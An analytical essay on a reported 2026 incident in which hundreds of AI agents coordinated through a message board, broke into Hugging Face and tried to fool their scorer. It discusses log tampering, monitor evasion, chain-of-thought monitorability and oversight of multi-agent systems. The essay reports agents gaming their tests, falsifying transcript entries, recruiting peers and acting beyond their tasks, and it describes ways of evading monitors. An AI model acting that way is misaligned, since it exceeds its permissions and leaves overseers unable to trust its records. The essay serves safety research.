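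OpenAI let in three outside investigators. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and one came from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the board, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

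These were general agents. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Greenblatt, the investigator from Redwood, estimates in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5% of the activity.

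### What the investigators could reconstruct

The investigators had the contents of the main board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. From these they established when the board began, how it grew hour by hour, which projects the agents pursued, and when most of the agents turned to Hugging Face. They also found the main organiser, an agent that took over research from the agent that had founded the board. While it was active, the organiser sent roughly a tenth of the assignments on the board. Other agents split up its assignments and passed them on, so nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that could be traced back to it.

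The three investigators could not have read all this themselves. If the messages and files averaged 100 words, one person would need about 58 working days to read the board alone, at the reading speed assumed in the previous section. The investigators had six days each on site, or 18 working days in total, and the transcripts were far longer than the messages. OpenAI gave them computing credits, and they used around $400,000 worth to have AI agents do much of the analysis. They describe those agents as often unreliable. Some of their figures, such as the organiser's share of the assignments, depend on an AI system having sorted the messages correctly.

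The messages used English words, but many were long strings of capitalised words joined by underscores, full of terms the agents had coined. "Poisoned", for example, described an agent that had already seen the secret code it was supposed to capture and so expected the scorer to disqualify it. Readers could learn these terms from context, but they could also misunderstand them. The investigators first took "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

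A more serious problem was that some records were false. Agents had developed a way to make a transcript show one command when they had run another. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained altered entries. In one, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". Every alteration the investigators found was an obvious small test like this. They could not rule out subtler ones, and the GPT-5.6 Sol classifiers they used to search for tampering had missed some known cases.

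An action log is usually a better check than an agent's own account, but in this case some agents falsified their action logs and did little to disguise their reasoning, so the reasoning helped expose the tampering. Tomašev and colleagues propose a tamper-proof log, which would have to be kept entirely out of the agents' reach. These agents spent days looking for ways to gain more access.

### Why nobody pieced it together in time

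OpenAI had much of this evidence before the attack. According to its technical report on the incident, agents began leaving each other notes during training in May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity later that month. On 27 June, after an alert from a monitoring tool, staff traced unusual traffic to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the software store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

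On 5 July, after the store crashed, staff found that agents had taken control of it. They shut it down, fixed the faults they knew about and let the tests resume on 7 July. The next day, agents found a new way to leave notes. According to the report, the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know about the board or understand its significance at that point. OpenAI noticed further suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the attack had ended, and connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July.

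OpenAI's staff had therefore seen the traffic, the notes and the captured software store, but those responsible for responding had no explanation of how these were connected. Better methods for looking inside a single model would not obviously have helped them connect the evidence. OpenAI claims the system-level guardrails on its products would have flagged the activity as unsafe, but the agents in this test ran without them.

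### Which agent caused the attack?

The definition of a decisive error gives no clear answer for this incident. The founder of the main board is an obvious candidate, but another agent had set up a different board about five hours earlier. If the founder had never written its first message, the others might have used the earlier board. The organiser is another candidate, but hundreds of agents joined the attack within hours of learning that it was possible, and other coordinators became active as the organiser's activity fell. A third candidate is the agent that found the Hugging Face credentials that made the attack possible. Perhaps no other agent would have found them in time, but with so many searching, it is hard to be confident.

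Nobody could settle the matter by rerunning the events with one agent removed. The investigators had no access to the internal model, and OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't use it either.

Some of the causes lay outside the agents. Many of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible. The software store was not designed to keep its users apart, and people had decided to let the tests continue. A system-level explanation has to include these facts, even though no single agent's transcript would show most of them.

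The group also changed what its members did. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, for example by trying to crash the program they were meant to test. A "recruiter" agent looked for volunteers with little budget left and pressed them to take part. An investigator who saw only a volunteer's actions would see no reason for it to risk its own task. METR judges that the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, and it attributes this partly to these experiments. It adds that the agents also got in each other's way and never found a general method of fooling the scorer.

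### Why did the agents join in?

The first explanation of the attack was that the agents were trying to steal the answers to a test. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for solutions that would let them pass ExploitGym. This explanation fit their actions well, since they had broken into a site that might hold those solutions.

In August, METR drew a different conclusion from the transcripts. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to work out the secret code for any of their tasks, so they had little need to steal it. But they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any code they had obtained improperly. METR concludes that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to learn how the scorer worked. Greenblatt reports that this was the most common reason in the agents' written reasoning. Other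 agents wanted solutions to their own tasks, or credentials and computing resources that the group could share.

The agents were wrong about the scorer. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check they feared. Explaining the attack therefore requires knowing about a false belief, which an investigator would struggle to infer from the agents' actions but could read in their reasoning. This is good evidence for Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's view that people can explain what language agents do by their beliefs and goals.

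When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them quickly joined it. METR reports that agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They took part because they thought it would help the group's research and because they tended to help their "peers".

That explains the attack through the agents' stated reasons, and METR presents its answers as preliminary. It doesn't explain why the model had those tendencies. The investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, and the investigators relied on what the agents did and wrote, not on the activations inside the network. They also don't know why the agents assumed that a scorer with access to their transcripts would ignore their reasoning. They suggest the agents may have learned not to worry about what they write in their reasoning, because OpenAI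 tries to avoid training its models on it. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log incidents like this and investigate the most serious ones, asking which "motives" drove the behaviour and how training and deployment produced them.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR took no payment, but it acknowledged that wanting companies to keep sharing such information had influenced its decisions about wording and redactions.

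### Can investigators trust written reasoning?

The revised account of the motive depends on the agents' written reasoning being reliable. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that such reasoning can leave out what really decided an answer. The July transcripts are more reassuring in one respect, because the agents wrote openly about cheating and then acted on what they wrote, but they could still have omitted other influences on their decisions.

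In September 2026 OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI warned in the model's documentation that its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, is less "monitorable" than that of earlier models, so its reasoning may be harder to read. The company called the change a "substantial decrease", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

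Monitorability is how well a model's written reasoning lets a reader catch its misbehaviour. Reasoning can be monitorable without being faithful, meaning without fully describing how the model reached its answer. For example, if an agent writes "I'll delete the failing test" and then deletes it, an overseer can catch the agent from that sentence, even if the real cause was a habit from training that the reasoning never mentions. But if the reasoning omits the deletion, it is a poor guide to both what the agent did and why.

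OpenAI tested Astra in ordinary conditions and in adversarial ones, where testers pushed the model to evade monitoring. In its safety overview, OpenAI concludes that models of Astra's class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, based largely on tests in which it told the model to do so. It also reports that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions. An investigator would still have to consider that a model able to hide its reasoning when told to might also do so unprompted, particularly after an incident in which agents had tried to falsify other records.

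OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides its reasoning inside unrelated text, and suggests that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That would make sense if the model needs to write out its reasoning only for long problems, just as a person can multiply 6 by 7 in their head but needs paper for 6,829 by 7,413. Days of planning with hundreds of other agents would then leave a written record, but a single small decision, such as whether to pass on a warning, might not.

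How much a model has to write down also depends on its design. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Astra uses a "looped" design, which can run information through the same layers of the network several times before producing the next piece of text, so more of the work can happen without appearing in words. Several safety experts told Fortune they feared that other companies would copy the design and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. They were not necessarily alarmed that Astra itself had become harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, called for an industry standard to prevent models' reasoning from becoming unreadable.

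### What remains in the messages

OpenAI's warning concerns only what Astra writes for itself. The messages between agents still show what each agent received. Agents that can't read each other's internal states also have to explain their plans to each other somewhere. Even without the transcripts, METR's investigators could have seen from the board that most of the work before the attack was meant to fool the scorer.

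A record made only of messages would leave out most of the evidence about individual agents. The board shows that an agent joined the attack, but the agent admitted in its private reasoning that the attack was out of bounds and gave its reasons there for joining anyway. The messages alone would therefore support an account of what the group was trying to do, but a much weaker account of why each member went along with it. They would also leave out any habit that an agent never mentioned to the others.

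A large group might still be easier to catch than a single agent. If each agent's reasoning independently had a 1% chance of giving away an attack, the chance that at least one of 700 agents would give it away would be 1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or about 99.9%. But most of the agents in July were copies of one model, and copies tend to leave out the same things, just as they tend to make the same mistakes. If the model never writes down a certain kind of decision, 700 transcripts may reveal no more about it than one.

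## What does this change about catastrophic risk?

A system isn't dangerous just because nobody can explain it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it works. Being unable to explain a system contributes to a catastrophe only if it keeps people from learning something they would otherwise have acted on in time, such as a dangerous capability, a harmful aim, or who could stop the system. Combining AI systems affects each of these differently.

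### Capabilities that only the group has

Developers usually test models for dangerous capabilities one at a time. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of what this could miss. Three narrow systems, one that plans research, one that predicts the properties of molecules and one that makes new chemicals, might together be able to design dangerous compounds far beyond the abilities of any one of them. This is one of the few examples in the literature on catastrophic risk whose components really are narrow.

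*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) found that testing models for misuse one at a time is inadequate, because people can misuse a combination of models that are each safe alone. Hammond and colleagues have since recommended testing groups of AI systems for dangerous capabilities, and Tomašev and colleagues want red teams, which attack a system to find its faults, to test groups too. But *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, still lists evaluating groups among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies need to fill.

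A group can also gain a capability while every member stays the same. Suppose a task needs 20 handovers between agents, and each handover succeeds 80% of the time. The group completes the task in about 1% of attempts (0.8²⁰). If a better protocol raises the success rate per handover to 99%, the group completes it in about 82% of attempts. Separate tests of each agent would give identical results before and after the change.

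*Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from a theoretical model, in which better routing or less noise between agents can tip a group into a new, coordinated state. But if the agents' own capacity is too low, even strong coordination can't tip the group. That is mildly reassuring about very simple components, though nobody has measured this minimum capacity for real systems.

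Today's groups of AI agents may be far from using the abilities they already have. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) describes agents that produce parallel monologues instead of building on each other's contributions, and attributes this to the structure of their interactions. It cites a 2010 study by Woolley and colleagues, in which the collective intelligence of human groups was almost unrelated to their members' average IQ and depended more on how evenly they took turns. If poor structure limits AI groups, they are less dangerous now, but someone who fixed it could quickly make them much more capable.

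Combining narrow systems therefore makes it more likely that a capability will go unnoticed. Explaining each agent better would do little to prevent this. Testing the agents as a group and recording how often handovers between them succeed would each do more.

### Aims that no member has

Hammond and colleagues propose ascribing goals to a group of AI systems whenever doing so helps predict its behaviour. Treating a termite colony as trying to build a mound predicts its behaviour well, even though no termite has a plan for one. Their example is a set of moderation bots on a social network. Each bot only increases engagement or filters out unwanted posts, but together they might steadily shift users' political views. They also suggest that agents that rely on each other could end up acting to preserve the group, even if no agent would act to preserve itself.

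They warn that interpretability methods for finding one agent's goals may not work on a group's goals. But they call the subject speculative. In February 2025, they knew of no case of collective agency among advanced agents, or of any case that posed an obvious risk. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, in which hundreds of agents pursued a project nobody had assigned, comes much closer to such a case.

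A better explanation would help most with this kind of failure, if it came early enough. The agents in July wrote their project down, so a reader who understood the messages could have recognised the aim. The moderation bots would be harder to catch. None of them would mention politics, and a faithful explanation of each bot would describe only engagement and filtering. An overseer would have to measure how users' opinions changed and then work out which combination of bots had caused the change.

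### Finding someone who can stop it

Suppose a harmful series of payments passes through agents that belong to five companies, and each company can show that its agent followed instructions. Tomašev and colleagues call this the "problem of many hands". They point out that corporate law already deals with a version of it by holding a company liable as a single entity, so a victim needn't identify the employee at fault. A similar approach might work for groups of agents. But it would mainly settle who pays afterwards, and in an emergency someone has to be able to intervene within hours.

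Reid and colleagues explain why that person may be hard to find. They distinguish between systems that one organisation governs, systems that several organisations run under shared rules, and open environments such as the public internet, where nobody is in charge. A log helps assign responsibility only if each entry can be traced to an identifiable agent and each agent to an owner. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could find only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents, or one for every 88. An agent without a fixed identity can also misbehave and return under another name.

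Even if every owner were identified, no single operator could halt a failure spreading across several platforms. Reid and colleagues add that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it stopped everyone else's agents.

A company that owns all fifty components of its system can switch them off as easily as it could one model. Combination makes shutdown harder mainly when the components belong to different organisations. A better explanation of the system would help identify which agents to stop, but it would not give anyone the authority to stop them.

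### Would anyone notice patchwork AGI?

A company that trained a generally intelligent model could find this out by testing it before release. Patchwork AGI, in which the general ability belongs to a network, may "lack a clear moment of arrival", as Tomašev and colleagues put it. If a network can do 40% of a broad set of human tasks in January, 55% in June and 70% in December, there is no particular day that year when it became general.

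They suggest watching for several signs.

- The tasks that only groups of agents can complete keep getting harder.
- New collaborations produce new kinds of ability at an increasing rate.
- Some agents form a stable cluster that exchanges a great deal of information. Overseers would look for these clusters in an interaction graph, a map with a point for each agent and a line between agents that communicate.
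- The collective suddenly gets better at solving problems while also gathering resources and coordinating more closely.

A cluster is weak evidence without the other signs. Agents that run a company's payroll would also communicate constantly and stay together for years. But a dangerous cluster might look unstable, because its agents can delete, copy and replace themselves while the group's work continues. Fake identities would distort the map further, since one agent could appear as fifty.

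Capable agents might also learn to stay just below any fixed threshold, for example by spreading out a burst of transactions that would trigger an alarm. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want overseers to keep the triggers secret and change them, as financial auditors do. Overseers must first be able to see the graph, however, and Reid and colleagues report that the infrastructure for such monitoring doesn't exist in open environments, where participants interact without a shared platform.

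*Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) adapts a factory method in which an engineer plots a measurement, such as the width of a bolt, and investigates when it falls outside set limits. If the measurements follow a normal distribution and the limits are three standard deviations from the average, only about one ordinary bolt in 370 sets off a false alarm. Fixed limits don't work for agents, whose behaviour drifts as they interact, so the paper develops charts that adapt to the drift. But limits that follow normal drift might also follow a slow rise in dangerous ability, so I expect the method to catch sudden changes better than gradual ones.

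### Four layers of safeguards

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of defence because they assume that any single measure will sometimes fail. The last column of the table combines their account with that of Reid and colleagues.

| Layer | Examples | What exists so far |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Agents trade in a controlled environment, under verified identities, and lose a deposit if they cause harm. Circuit breakers pause trading when activity becomes abnormal. | Financial markets use circuit breakers. Technical standards for digital identity are mature, but agents have no widely trusted issuer. |
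| Baseline agent safety | Each agent must resist malicious instructions, stop when told to and behave acceptably alone. | Developers routinely train models on human preferences. Reliable containment and interpretability remain unsolved. |
| Monitoring and oversight | Automated systems watch for the signs of patchwork AGI, and independent people can intervene. | One organisation can monitor its own agents. Nobody can monitor an open population. |
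| Regulation | Laws assign liability, insurers charge more for risky agents, and governments limit concentrations of power. | Corporate law and insurance offer models, but groups of agents need new legal structures. |

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of these measures are not yet fully developed in practice. They cite no trial of all four layers together, and a trial in one company's sandbox would be weak evidence of how the layers would perform on the open internet.

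As with voters, extra layers help only if they don't all make the same mistakes. If each of the four layers independently misses one dangerous event in ten, all four will miss only one in 10,000 (0.1⁴). Much of that protection would disappear if the same language model judged the agents' work, monitored their messages and attacked the system in tests.

Some measures also conflict with the reasons for using agents. A sealed market would be safe but nearly useless, because agents have to affect the outside world to be worth running, and every connection to that world is a possible escape route. Requiring human approval for important actions would help until the agents made more requests than people could read. Safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, so agents with fewer checks may attract more customers unless buyers will pay extra for certified ones. Whoever runs the central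 registry would hold a great deal of power, which people or agents might try to seize.

The theoretical work on coordination supports putting effort into the first layer. In that model, a platform's operator controls every factor that determines whether a group of agents shifts into the coordinated state, except the agents' own capacity. By limiting routing and communication early, the operator could therefore prevent the shift without understanding how any agent works internally.

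### What laws and company rules assess

The European Union's AI Act applies its heaviest duties for general-purpose AI at the level of the individual model. The provider of a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" must assess and reduce risks from the model's development, sale or use. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) calls these duties the Act's most significant response to the problems agents pose, and notes that the accompanying Code of Practice lists loss of control as one of four specified risks. Because the duty covers a model's use, it could plausibly extend to use in a group, although the assessment still starts from one provider's model.

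*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) explains that a model counts as a systemic risk only if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. A group of weaker models might never meet that condition, even if the group could do as much as the most advanced model.

Narrow components can fall outside the EU AI Act's duties on systemic risk. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) examines ESM3, a specialised biology model, and concludes that regulators don't seem able to classify it as a general-purpose model with systemic risk under the current rules. Its provider would then have no duty under the Act to reduce risks such as the model helping someone make biological weapons.

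The law also has rules for systems, but they leave gaps. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), no EU instrument requires anyone to classify the risks of compound AI systems, in which components that each comply with the law can together produce harmful behaviour. The paper also describes how a coordinator's impact assessment may leave out people affected by a sub-agent's output, because the coordinator's stated purpose doesn't describe what that sub-agent does.

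The companies' own rules are similar, with some room for groups of models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of dangerous capability, and *Updating our Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for "covered systems" that reach its High level. But OpenAI defines its Critical level for cybersecurity by what "a model" can do, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Testers could run many copies of the model together under that definition, but it doesn't obviously cover two models from different companies that could meet the standard only as a pair. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for the EU's Code of Practice, likewise describes how the company assesses covered models. OpenAI may change its approach, since eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*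 (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies on published Risk Reports. In the first, Anthropic evaluates how far its "AI systems" pose catastrophic risks. That term is broader than a single model and could include a group of Anthropic's own agents working inside the company. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the added transparency but notes that the reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, the power to request an outside review.

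None of this gives anyone a clear duty to test one company's model in combination with another's. A developer can't easily test a combination that a customer later assembles from products the developer has never seen.

### Could tests replace explanations?

Some people would put the effort into testing systems instead of explaining them. Whoever decides whether to release a system mainly needs to know what it will do, and a test can show that directly. If 3,000 representative runs produce no disaster, we can be 95% confident that the chance of a disaster is below about 1 in 1,000 per run, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. This doesn't require understanding the system's internals. Tomašev and colleagues include interpretability among their safeguards but say it can't yet replace thorough tests of behaviour.

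But 1 in 1,000 is a weak guarantee for a system that runs a million times a day. Making the tests "representative" is a bigger problem, because a network of 1,000 agents contains about 41 billion possible groups of four. Testing each group for one minute would take a thousand computers about 79 years, and by then the agents would have changed.

Reid and colleagues give the example of an agent that books restaurant tables. It passes its tests in a marketplace with a handful of rivals. Six months later, it faces dozens of agents from many companies, with new strategies and less time to respond, so the old result no longer applies. Tests can also prove that a capability exists with a single success, but no number of failures can rule it out. This matters most when an agent has a reason to hide what it can do.

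Explanation can make testing more manageable by showing which differences between agents matter. If the 1,000 agents ran on three models, and only an agent's model affected how it behaved in a group, there would be 15 kinds of group of four to test instead of 41 billion groups. Differences in tools and memories would raise that number, and the contracts between components described earlier would lower it.

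The balance between the two methods depends on the components. For a fixed chain of narrow systems with simple outputs, tests and contracts may be enough. Tests go out of date fastest for general agents in an open network, which are also the hardest to explain, so overseers would have to keep testing them after release. Reid and colleagues suggest updating the tests regularly and comparing each agent with its own past behaviour, which at least gives its owner a reference point that doesn't change when the market does.

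### One powerful model or many ordinary ones?

Drexler describes the classic fear as a single agent that improves itself until it has enormous power relative to the rest of the world. He thinks AI services reduce that danger. People who can already buy every service they need have less reason to build such an agent, and if someone builds one anyway, other services can help monitor and control it.

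He still sees several risks. The services would include building new AI systems, which could help someone create a dangerous agent. They could also help people who want to do harm, or supply addictive products that are bad for the people who enjoy them. He warns that connected services could start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it, and says there is no clear boundary between agents and other systems. Somebody might also build an open-ended agent on purpose, such as one whose only goal is to make money.

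Hammond and colleagues worry about harms that could occur without a dominant agent or general intelligence. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may fight, and agents that should compete may collude. Making each agent obey its owner doesn't prevent fighting, because the owners may have opposing interests. For example, two military systems could escalate a crisis even if both obeyed their owners perfectly.

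There are good reasons to think that one highly capable model remains the main danger. It could do harm without partners, and researchers don't yet know how to make even one such model safe, which Hammond and colleagues give as a reason for the neglect of groups. In the experiments described earlier, a group's performance also depended heavily on the quality of its underlying models. When most members are copies of one model, as they were in July, the copies share any dangerous tendency that model has, so fixing the model might do more good than monitoring the network.

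The two dangers can also grow together. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence: larger models, new kinds of AI, AI that improves AI, and large groups of agents. They say several of these could happen at once. Franklin also co-wrote the patchwork AGI paper, so taking groups seriously evidently doesn't require dismissing single models. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task could fall at least fourfold each year if recent trends continue. At a fourfold annual fall, a budget that now runs one agent would, after five years, run about 1,000 agents (4⁵ = 1,024) or a single, much larger model.

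These positions differ mainly on when the work is finished, and less on what to do. Tomašev and colleagues also want every agent to be safe on its own, which is their second layer. A developer can do much of the important testing before release if a single model is the main danger. But if the danger also comes from groups, someone has to keep testing as long as agents keep joining, and at present nobody is responsible for doing that on the open internet.
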